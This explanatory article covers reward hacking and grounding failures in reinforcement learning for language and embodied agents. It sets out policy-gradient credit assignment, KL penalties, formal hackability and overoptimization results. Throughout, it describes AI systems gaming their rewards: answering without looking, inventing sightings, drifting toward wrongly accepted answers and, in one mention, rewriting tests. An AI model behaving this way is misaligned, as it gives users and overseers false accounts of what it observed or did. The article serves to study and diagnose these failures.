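# Reward hacking and grounding failures in reinforcement learning for language-generating agents

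## Reward, grounding and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule turns that output into a number called the reward, and a training step makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers use this method in the later stages of training language models, including models that take in images or move an agent through a building. The reward almost always stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer is true. Training can therefore raise the reward without improving what it stands for, a problem called reward hacking. When a model is supposed to report on a document, a picture or a room, it often loses its grounding, meaning that its answers no longer come from the evidence.

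An agent can earn reward for an answer it has not checked. For example, a household agent that receives camera images and chooses its own movements is asked, "Where is the mug?" It turns once in the hallway and answers "on the kitchen table" without ever entering the kitchen. A checking program marks the answer correct because it matches the one on file.

The model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs given the question and the images so far. The turn, the stop and the sentence together form one *rollout*, a single sample from that distribution. The checker gives the whole rollout 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a *sequence-level reward* because the decision to stop walking gets no separate score. It is also a *proxy reward* because it measures string matching, while the *intended goal* is an agent that goes and finds out the answer. This agent did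 not do that, so its answer lacks *grounding*, meaning that nothing the camera recorded led to it.

*MIRL* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions about images, shows the gap between reward and grounding in its notation, where the image is an input to the policy but does not appear in the reward. The policy π(y | I, q) is a distribution over responses y given an image I and a question q. The reward is 1 if the final answer in y equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

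Searching can still earn more reward than guessing under such a rule. Suppose the mug is on the kitchen table in six homes out of ten. A policy that always guesses the table averages 0.6, while one that searches and reports correctly nine times in ten averages 0.9, so training that rewards only the answer will favour searching. If the agent keeps jamming in doorways and its searches succeed only half the time, guessing scores higher. The incentive to search depends on the margin between the search policy's score and the *blind baseline*, the score a model reaches with its observations withheld.

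In tests of existing agents, the gain from looking before answering has ranged from tiny to large. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, describe an agent that reached none of its targets in 200 simulated episodes but still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the same model managed without images. For questions about scans of real interiors, *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) reports 38.9% for answering from the question alone and 84.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon exploring by itself. On such questions, a capable explorer has a lot to gain from looking, even if only the answer is rewarded.

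### Four ways a rollout can end

Whether an answer is right is separate from whether it is grounded. An agent that enters the kitchen, sees the mug on the table and reports it there is right and grounded. If someone moves the mug to the dishwasher a minute later, the same report is wrong but still grounded, as is a faithful summary of a mistaken news story. If the agent instead guesses from the hallway that the mug is on the table, its answer is ungrounded even when it is right, and both ungrounded and wrong when the mug is in the bedroom.

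The checker gives these rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, in that order. The grounded correct answer and the lucky one get the same reward, so training reinforces both equally. The agent whose evidence went stale scores lower than the agent that never had any evidence. To distinguish these cases, a scorer would need information beyond the final answer, such as where the camera went or what the agent would have answered if the mug had been elsewhere.

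Those two kinds of information correspond to the two conditions for grounding: the evidence has to support the answer, and the answer has to depend on the evidence. If an agent's camera records the mug but the agent answers out of habit, the evidence supports the answer but didn't influence it. If the agent mistakes a sugar bowl for the mug, its answer depends on what the camera recorded, but the recording doesn't support it. Outcome rewards require neither condition. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't describe a policy that learned to answer without the image as having failed to look, because nothing required it to.

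Researchers studying summarisation encountered correct but ungrounded answers well before those studying household agents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark every span that the source did not support in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. Such cases were the exception in their sample. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported content, most of it from outside the article, and over 90% of these outside additions were false.

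Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reached a milder conclusion, finding that much of the content a reader could not infer from the source was still true. The share probably depends on the system. Maynez and colleagues had already found the highest proportion of true additions in models with extensive pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. If that pattern holds, true but ungrounded answers become more common as models learn more facts, and a reward for correctness lets more of them through.

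Both papers say a true addition can improve a summary, which is reasonable for background facts. The argument applies poorly to the mug, because people tend to ask where a mug is when it is not in its usual place, and a guess from habit would then be wrong.

### Two contested words

"Grounding" is also used more loosely than above. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observe that language-processing researchers use the term for any linking of text to data or to a non-text input, while in cognitive science it means the process two speakers use to establish the shared information they need to communicate. A model that takes images as input is grounded in the loose sense even if the images never affect its answers. The stricter sense, which requires both support and dependence, describes what a reward can succeed or fail to produce.

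The meaning of "hallucination" has drifted too. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering would call it true. The paper proposes stating in advance which reference world settles what is true, which part of it the model can observe, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, and claims which that world leaves open count as unknown.

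By this definition, "on the kitchen table" is not a hallucination if the mug happens to be there, but "I can see it on the kitchen table" would be, because the record of the rollout contradicts it. In the older sense, from summarisation, a hallucination is content stated as fact that the evidence does not support, which covers both sentences. This sense is more useful for studying rewards because a guess still counts as a hallucination when it turns out to be correct.

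### When an error counts as reward hacking

Models hallucinate before any reinforcement learning has taken place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. They turn the language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, according to whether the model assigns them more or less than a threshold probability. Its error rate as a writer then satisfies

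error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays show the bound at work. They follow no learnable pattern, so the misclassification rate is high, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so V/E is close to zero. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. No reward is involved. Later grading that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know" can keep the guessing alive, but it did not start it.

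Reward hacking is an effect of optimisation, and formal definitions differ on how to capture it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. For example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but its proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the true reward for the two rooms is twice as high. If the proxy counts the bedroom as well, no such reversal exists, so in this example the proxy can omit one room without being hackable, but not two.

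Proxies rarely pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions avoid every reversal only if one of them is constant and so carries no information. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one cannot tell from a proxy's hackability whether the trained policy will perform well or badly.

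Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for a language model is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars earn reward for high average traffic speed, which correlates with short commutes among ordinary drivers. The optimised cars block the on-ramp, so motorway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely, and the true reward drops from about −2,280 to −57,380.

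A claim of reward hacking needs evidence that the proxy rose during training, that the goal did not, and that optimising the proxy caused them to diverge. Laidlaw and colleagues go further and require the goal to fall. For grounding, a goal that fails to improve is already a problem, because a policy that has learned to guess better can raise its score without using its observations any more than before. Causation is the hardest part to establish because it requires a comparison, such as a second run from the same starting model on the same data with a different reward.

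Suppose that before training, the household agent entered the right room in 40% of its rollouts and matched the answer in 50%, and that after training it entered in 10% and matched in 62%. With a suitable control run, that change would count as hacking. If the agent never left the hallway even before training, its grounding failure has another origin. Garg and colleagues tested a released model without training it on their questions, so their result belongs in this second group. It shows that an accuracy score can hide a failure to look, but not what caused the failure. A single transcript is also not enough to diagnose hacking, because a guess made from the hallway reads the same whether or not training taught it.

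### The name, and a general account

Reward hacking was observed before it had a name. Skalse and colleagues cite an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation, and a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items. They also point to Goodhart's law, the principle that optimising a measure tends to spoil it as a measure, which is attributed to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, made reward hacking one of the named research problems of AI safety. Its example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and "might simply close its eyes". Closing its eyes earns the robot more reward, whereas the mug-finding agent earns the same reward for a right answer whether or not it looks.

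*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), proposes one explanation for the many known cases, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It names three forces. *Objective compression* is the loss of detail when a scorer reduces everything people want from an answer to one number. Many different behaviours then get the same score and form what the survey calls an equivalence class. A valid proof and a fabricated one can fall into the same class, as can every rollout that ends in "on the kitchen table". *Optimisation amplification* is the pressure of training, which moves the policy towards whichever members of the class are easiest to produce, such as a guess, which takes no steps. *Evaluator–policy co-adaptation* arises when developers update the scorer and the policy in turn, and the two end up with the same blind spots.

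Compression and amplification are enough to explain the mug case, since its checker never changes. In the survey's four-level scheme, it would count as representation-level exploitation, where the policy produces the outcome without doing the work. The other levels are exploiting surface features such as length, exploiting the scorer's weaknesses, and tampering with the environment, for instance by rewriting the tests.

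The hypothesis is good for identifying where to look for reward hacking but weak at predicting how much to expect. Every reward involves compression, so compression alone cannot separate the runs that go wrong from those that go well. The survey also defines a "proxy gap" as the true value of an answer minus its proxy score, but this subtraction is meaningful only if both are on the same scale, which a learned score generally does not guarantee. The survey's other formulation, that a proxy is misspecified when it ranks answers differently from the true objective, is more robust because it does not need a shared scale.

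### Families of reward

The information a reward discards depends on its inputs. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that rewards and the metrics researchers use to evaluate text do the same job, and traces how the inputs to rewards have changed. Early work on translation, captioning and summarisation rewarded words shared with a reference text. Researchers then turned to measures of similar meaning, followed by models trained on human preferences and then language models acting as judges. They now also use automatic checks of the final answer.

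| Family | Inputs to the score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Wording of the answer and of a reference answer | Truth: one wrong name barely lowers the overlap |
| Judges | The answer as a human rater or judge model perceives it | Errors the judge cannot detect |
| Answer matching | The final answer and a reference answer | How the policy arrived at it, luck included |
| Claim checking | Separate factual claims, set against documents or search results | What the answer leaves out |
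| Visual evidence | Regions or objects that the policy cites from the image | Whether the answer came from them |
| Task success | The state of the environment after the rollout | Whether the policy's words fit what it observed |

Many training runs combine different families of reward. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) combines a score for the image regions a model cites with rewards for a correct answer and a valid format. For agents that act, *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) rewards the environment's progress from its initial state towards the goal state, and separately rewards referring to the right objects in view. The separate reward is useful because completing a task is poor evidence that the agent relied on its own descriptions. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) distinguishes the two for embodied agents in general.

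Combining a reward for reasoning with a reward for the answer does not by itself close the gap between reward and grounding. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) concerns models that reason in text and then draw a box around an object in a photograph. When the reward measured only the box's overlap with the correct one, a model could place the box well after irrelevant reasoning. Adding a second reward for the reasoning left a loophole, because when rewards are summed, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Relevant reasoning and an accurate box therefore need not occur in the same rollout.

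## How one score for a whole answer changes a model

Training uses a score in much the same way whether it comes from a string-matching program or a judge model. A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In one training step, the training program samples several answers, scores them and subtracts a baseline from each score. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token more probable in answers that scored above the baseline and less probable in answers that scored below it.

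The *policy gradient* gives the direction of that adjustment:

∇J = E[ (r(y) − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

J is the average reward, E is an average over the answers y that the policy samples for a question x, and b is the baseline. Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make one token more probable after the tokens before it. The advantage, r(y) − b, multiplies the whole sum. The formula uses the value of the reward but not its slope, so the reward can be a yes-or-no check or a count of matching words.

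Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* that the baseline doesn't change the average adjustment. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting the same baseline from every score cancel out. But a training step uses only a few samples, and without a good baseline the adjustments vary a lot from one step to the next.

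Rennie and colleagues use the score of the model's own *greedy* answer, produced by always taking the most probable next token, as the baseline. A sampled answer gains probability only if it scores higher than the greedy one. Suppose the household agent's greedy rollout is to guess from the hallway that the mug is on the kitchen table. In homes where the guess is right, it scores 1, so a successful search has an advantage of 0 and a failed one −1. In homes where the guess is wrong, it scores 0 and a successful search has an advantage of +1, so searching gains probability only in these homes.

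### Credit for every token

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

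If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. For the question about the mug, the group might look like this:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the kitchen and reports the mug it saw on the table | 1 | +1 |
| Stays in the hallway and writes "I can see it by the kettle, on the kitchen table" | 1 | +1 |
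| Enters the kitchen and takes a sugar bowl on the counter for the mug | 0 | −1 |
| Searches the bedroom, reports correctly that the mug is not there and runs out of steps | 0 | −1 |

The words "I can see it by the kettle" describe something the camera never recorded, but they get +1 along with the rest of their rollout, while the accurate report about the bedroom gets −1. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage when the only reward arrives at the end. GRPO also divides each answer's total by its length, so a token in a long answer moves the model less than one in a short answer, but all tokens within an answer still count equally.

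The strength of the push depends on the group. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if all four were lucky guesses. If only one of the four is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A lucky guess therefore gets a stronger push on a question the model usually gets wrong than on one it gets right half the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation because of this kind of bias. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard questions with few correct answers, which may be worth learning from.

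If the invented sighting neither raises nor lowers the chance of a match, it will turn up in failed rollouts as often as its alternatives do. The pushes then cancel out over many groups, so a single push of +1 does not make the sighting steadily more common. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the result as noise. It splits a rollout's advantage into a contribution from each token, and in a long answer the contributions of all the other tokens swamp that of the token being updated. On this account, a reward for the final answer does nothing to discourage invented evidence, which stays about as common as it was.

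The pushes cancel only while the invention is unrelated to everything that affects the score. They no longer cancel if, for example, a judge model gives higher scores to answers that cite a sighting. The same parameters also produce many different behaviours, so reinforcing one can strengthen another.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this favours wrong answers. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker gives each answer 1 or 0. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.60 to 0.70 and q from 0.20 to 0.35, the average reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 48% to 45.5%.

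For idealised training in very small steps, q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the parameter directions that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more probable. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so wrong answers that are already common tend to become more so. The first term is positive if moving away from rejected answers also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones, and it can be negative enough to reverse the growth.

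In the simplest case, a policy has three possible outputs, one of each kind, with one adjustable parameter for each. The condition then reduces to q > ½. The algebra requires only that the accepted answers fall into two groups, so it also applies to grounded and lucky answers. If most of this simple policy's accepted answers are lucky at the start, training shifts it further towards lucky answers, and otherwise shifts it away from them. A real network has no such exact threshold, but the starting model's tendencies still affect the result.

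Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose answers were accepted more often but were correct less often as training went on. They prove that no analysis of the training record alone could detect this. The sampled answers, scores and gradients have the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly wrong, because correctness affects the record only through the checker.

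Finer-grained credit helps only to the extent that it adds new information. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews methods that give separate advantages to segments of an answer, or concentrate the update on tokens likely to have mattered. Methods that use only the final score can reduce noise, but they still provide no basis for rewarding or penalizing a fabricated sentence that doesn't affect the score. In 2016, Rennie and colleagues tried a baseline that changes from word to word and found no significant further gain for captions.

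*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports unsupported claims in models' reasoning even when the final answer is right. It proposes an automatic check of whether the given evidence supports each sentence, and uses the result to raise or lower the advantages of the tokens in that sentence. The invented sighting could then receive a negative advantage even in a rewarded rollout, if the checker has access to what the camera recorded.

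### What the KL penalty allows

Most training runs also charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their starting probability. The objective becomes

maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where β sets the price of moving. For each question, the best policy has an exact form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

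π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, the objective is highest when π equals π*.

For example, a model might have two possible answers to a question. The grounded answer has a starting probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.5, perhaps because it is hesitant. The other answer is fluent but ungrounded, with a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1.0.

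| Policy | Weight of grounded answer | Weight of ungrounded answer | Share ungrounded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.55 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 | 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 | 23% | 0.62 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9 × e⁵ ≈ 134 | 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 | 94% | 0.97 |

With the penalty, training multiplies the odds of the ungrounded answer by exp(0.5/β), where 0.5 is the difference between the two rewards. The factor is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1, and the two answers become equally likely at about β = 0.23. The penalty slows the shift towards the ungrounded answer, but no value of β reverses the preference for it.

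Developers often use much smaller values of β. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for another while training them to make fewer factual errors. At 0.001, a reward gap of 0.5 would multiply the odds by e⁵⁰⁰. Real training stops long before the odds shift that far, so with a small β, how much the model changes depends more on the length of the run than on the formula.

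If two answers get the same reward, their exponential factors are equal and the odds between them do not change. If the starting model produces three grounded correct answers for every lucky one, the optimal model will too, however small β is. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the solution as the updated belief. In these terms, two answers with the same reward are hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, so the update does not favor either one.

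Actual training may not preserve those odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, a network that cannot represent π* exactly will tend to collapse onto a few accepted answers. Concentrating on one accepted answer is easy to learn and gets nearly the full reward, while reproducing the starting model's variety of accepted answers is hard. The argument does not determine which answers survive, and a matching reward gives grounded answers no higher score than other accepted ones.

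### The formal definition of a hackable proxy

In the table above, each step down raises the average reward and lowers the share of grounded answers. Such a reversal is what makes a proxy hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. In symbols, with J₁(π) and J₂(π) as the average rewards of a policy π under two reward functions in a given environment, the set of policies under consideration must contain π and π′ for which

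J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the share of grounded answers, the starting model and the β = 0.5 policy are one such pair, and one pair is enough. A checker that scores a lucky policy and a grounded one equally does not produce a reversal, because ties do not count. It produces one when guessing scores higher, as it does for the agent that guesses right in 60% of homes but completes only half of its searches.

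The proof that almost every useful proxy is hackable is simplest for policies that can choose at random between two plans at the start. Suppose neither reward is constant and there are no reversals, meaning no two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Then one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Any third policy scores the same on the first reward as a mixture that follows the best policy with probability u and the worst otherwise, and the same on the second reward as such a mixture with probability v. If u and v differed, a mixture with a probability between them would beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is a reversal. So u must equal v for every policy, and the two rankings agree.

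The theorem still applies when we consider only policies with a high proxy score, because it covers any set that contains a continuous region of policies. The policies within a fixed KL distance of the starting model also form such a set. Skalse and colleagues guarantee that useful unhackable proxies exist only for finite sets of policies, and a network whose probabilities vary continuously is not limited to a finite set.

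The definition shows only that a high proxy score does not guarantee a good policy. It does not measure how likely training is to move from π to π′, or how much true reward would be lost. The reversal may be tiny, or it may involve behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. The robot is unlikely to solve climate change, so it does not matter that a policy that does so gets a low proxy score. They leave the frequency and severity of hacking to experiment.

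### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the intended goal throughout training would have taken a great many human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which one the gold model scored higher, then used these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised GPT-3-series language models to score highly on a proxy and recorded the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

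They used two methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves for the gain in gold score were

best-of-n: R = d (a − c d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − c log d)

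The constants a and c differ between the methods and vary with the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2c and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, average true reward rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score and never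 falls.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance and acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues thought both results might depend on their settings.

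The design also leaves out errors in the gold model itself, which matter for grounding. The gold model stands in for human judgement, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge can differ from what people want. If the gold model has no access to the evidence, it may give a high score to a convincing invention, just as the proxy does, and the gold curve will keep rising while grounding gets worse.

Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall with other kinds of reward. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to combine a few numbers into a target, such as 2, 3, 4 and 6 into 24. They could check answers with arithmetic, so they ran PPO on the true reward as well as on a learned one. With the true reward, accuracy kept improving. With the learned reward, it improved for about 2,500 steps and then dropped below its starting level, which ties the decline to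 the learned reward rather than to PPO. A strong KL penalty blocked learning, and a weak one let performance drop.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward was a checklist of criteria. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the finding that policy size has a weak effect. In models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points in all three.

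The decline need not mean that the model has lost an ability. *Better Call Reward* (2026) observed a similar curve for legal questions and traced it to the policy switching to a different kind of output, which the paper describes as strategic abstention. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites evidence that direct preference methods, which train the policy on human choices without a separate reward model, also degrade as the policy moves far from the starting model.

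The same survey reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each retraining helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds c × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

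An earlier study found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Their model treats optimisation as picking the best from many random draws. More draws give a better best answer, but with rapidly diminishing returns, and comparisons help only with the answers they cover. A KL budget much larger than log M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

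To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M increases by only about 40% over that range. It fitted the peak gold scores well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but log M without the square root reached 0.990. The data are therefore stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

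## Rewards for resembling a reference text

The oldest rewards for generated text measure how closely the policy's answer resembles a reference answer. Researchers already used such measures to evaluate their systems. The measures scored whole outputs, but the systems were trained to predict the next word of a human text. As Gehrmann recounts, reinforcement learning offered a way to train directly on the evaluation score.

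These rewards measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, without checking the answer against the image, room or document. Looking at that evidence earns a policy more reward only if it brings its wording closer to the reference.

### What the measures compute

The simplest word-overlap measure is *unigram F1*. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

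F1 = 2m / (a + r)

Here m is the number of shared words, counting repeats, and a and r are the lengths of the answer and the reference. Suppose the reference is "The mug is on the kitchen table". The false answer "The mug is on the kitchen floor" shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 12/14, or 0.86. The true answer "It's on the table" shares three of its four words and scores 6/11, or 0.55.

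BLEU, a measure from machine translation, computes precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of these four precisions and lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE is a family of measures from summarisation. ROUGE-L, the version most often used as a reward, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes F1 from its length.

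| Answer | True? | Unigram F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug is on the kitchen floor | No | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| It's on the table | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| The table is on the kitchen mug | No | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The nonsensical third answer contains exactly the words of the reference, so its unigram F1 is perfect. Its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores are lower because these metrics account for word order, but they are still higher than the true answer's. The true answer's BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, although many implementations use smoothing to avoid such zeros.

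CIDEr scores an image caption by comparing it with several human captions of the same image. It represents each caption as a list of weights for its words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that appear in the captions of few images. The score is the average cosine similarity between the caption's list and each human caption's list.

Embedding measures try to compare meaning instead of wording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The similarity between an answer with embedding u and a reference with embedding v is the cosine of the angle between them:

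cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

BERTScore applies the same idea word by word. It gives each word an embedding that depends on its context, then pairs each word of the answer with the most similar word of the reference. The average similarity of these pairs is the precision. Pairing each word of the reference with the most similar word of the answer gives the recall, and the two are combined into an F1 score.

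Such measures can give a high score to a paraphrase such as "It's on the table", but also to a wrong answer about the same sort of thing. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, give the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings, though they report no score for the pair. They also asked small language models to guess the instruction behind each of four responses, and then chose the response whose guessed instruction was most similar to the real one. Choosing at random would find the best response 25% of the time. Measuring similarity with unigram F1 found it 37.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for BERTScore and only 27.7% for sentence embeddings.

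Wang and colleagues suggest that F1 did best because instructions are short and a single changed name or date can alter what they ask for. Statements about where a mug is are also short, and one changed word can alter their meaning. But the experiment compared instructions, so it does not show how the measures would rank answers.

### When a guess raises the score

Overlap rewards can make guessing profitable even when the guess is probably wrong. Suppose a caption has a words, m of which match the reference, and the policy considers adding one more word that has probability p of matching. The expected F1 becomes 2(m + p) / (a + r + 1). This is higher than before whenever

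p > m / (a + r)

and the right-hand side is half the current F1. A caption with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains on average from any extra word with more than a 25% chance of appearing in the reference. If 30% of reference captions for beach photographs mention a surfboard, adding "surfboard" to every such caption raises the average score, although the word will match in only three cases out of ten. CIDEr's cosine gives roughly the same threshold for a small addition when the two captions have similar total weight.

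The threshold is lowest when the caption matches the reference poorly, so even an unlikely guess is worth adding. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest on images the model describes badly. Looking closely at the photograph would still earn a higher reward, because it would raise p for objects that are present and lower it for objects that are absent. But a policy that cannot detect whether a surfboard is present earns more on average by mentioning one.

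### Captions with objects that are not there

Captioning researchers adopted CIDEr as a reward after Rennie and colleagues introduced their self-critical baseline. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, then examined how such training affected the truth of the captions. They designed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has a version for captions and one for objects:

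CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

CHAIRi = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. A program uses a list of synonyms to match words to objects, so "player" counts as a person. It treats an object as present if annotators outlined it in the image or a human caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of captions and say "table" for things the annotators did not label as dining tables. CHAIR does not count wrong colours, actions or numbers as errors.

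Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models trained to predict the next word with versions trained on CIDEr:

| Model | CIDEr without and with CIDEr training | Captions with an absent object, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
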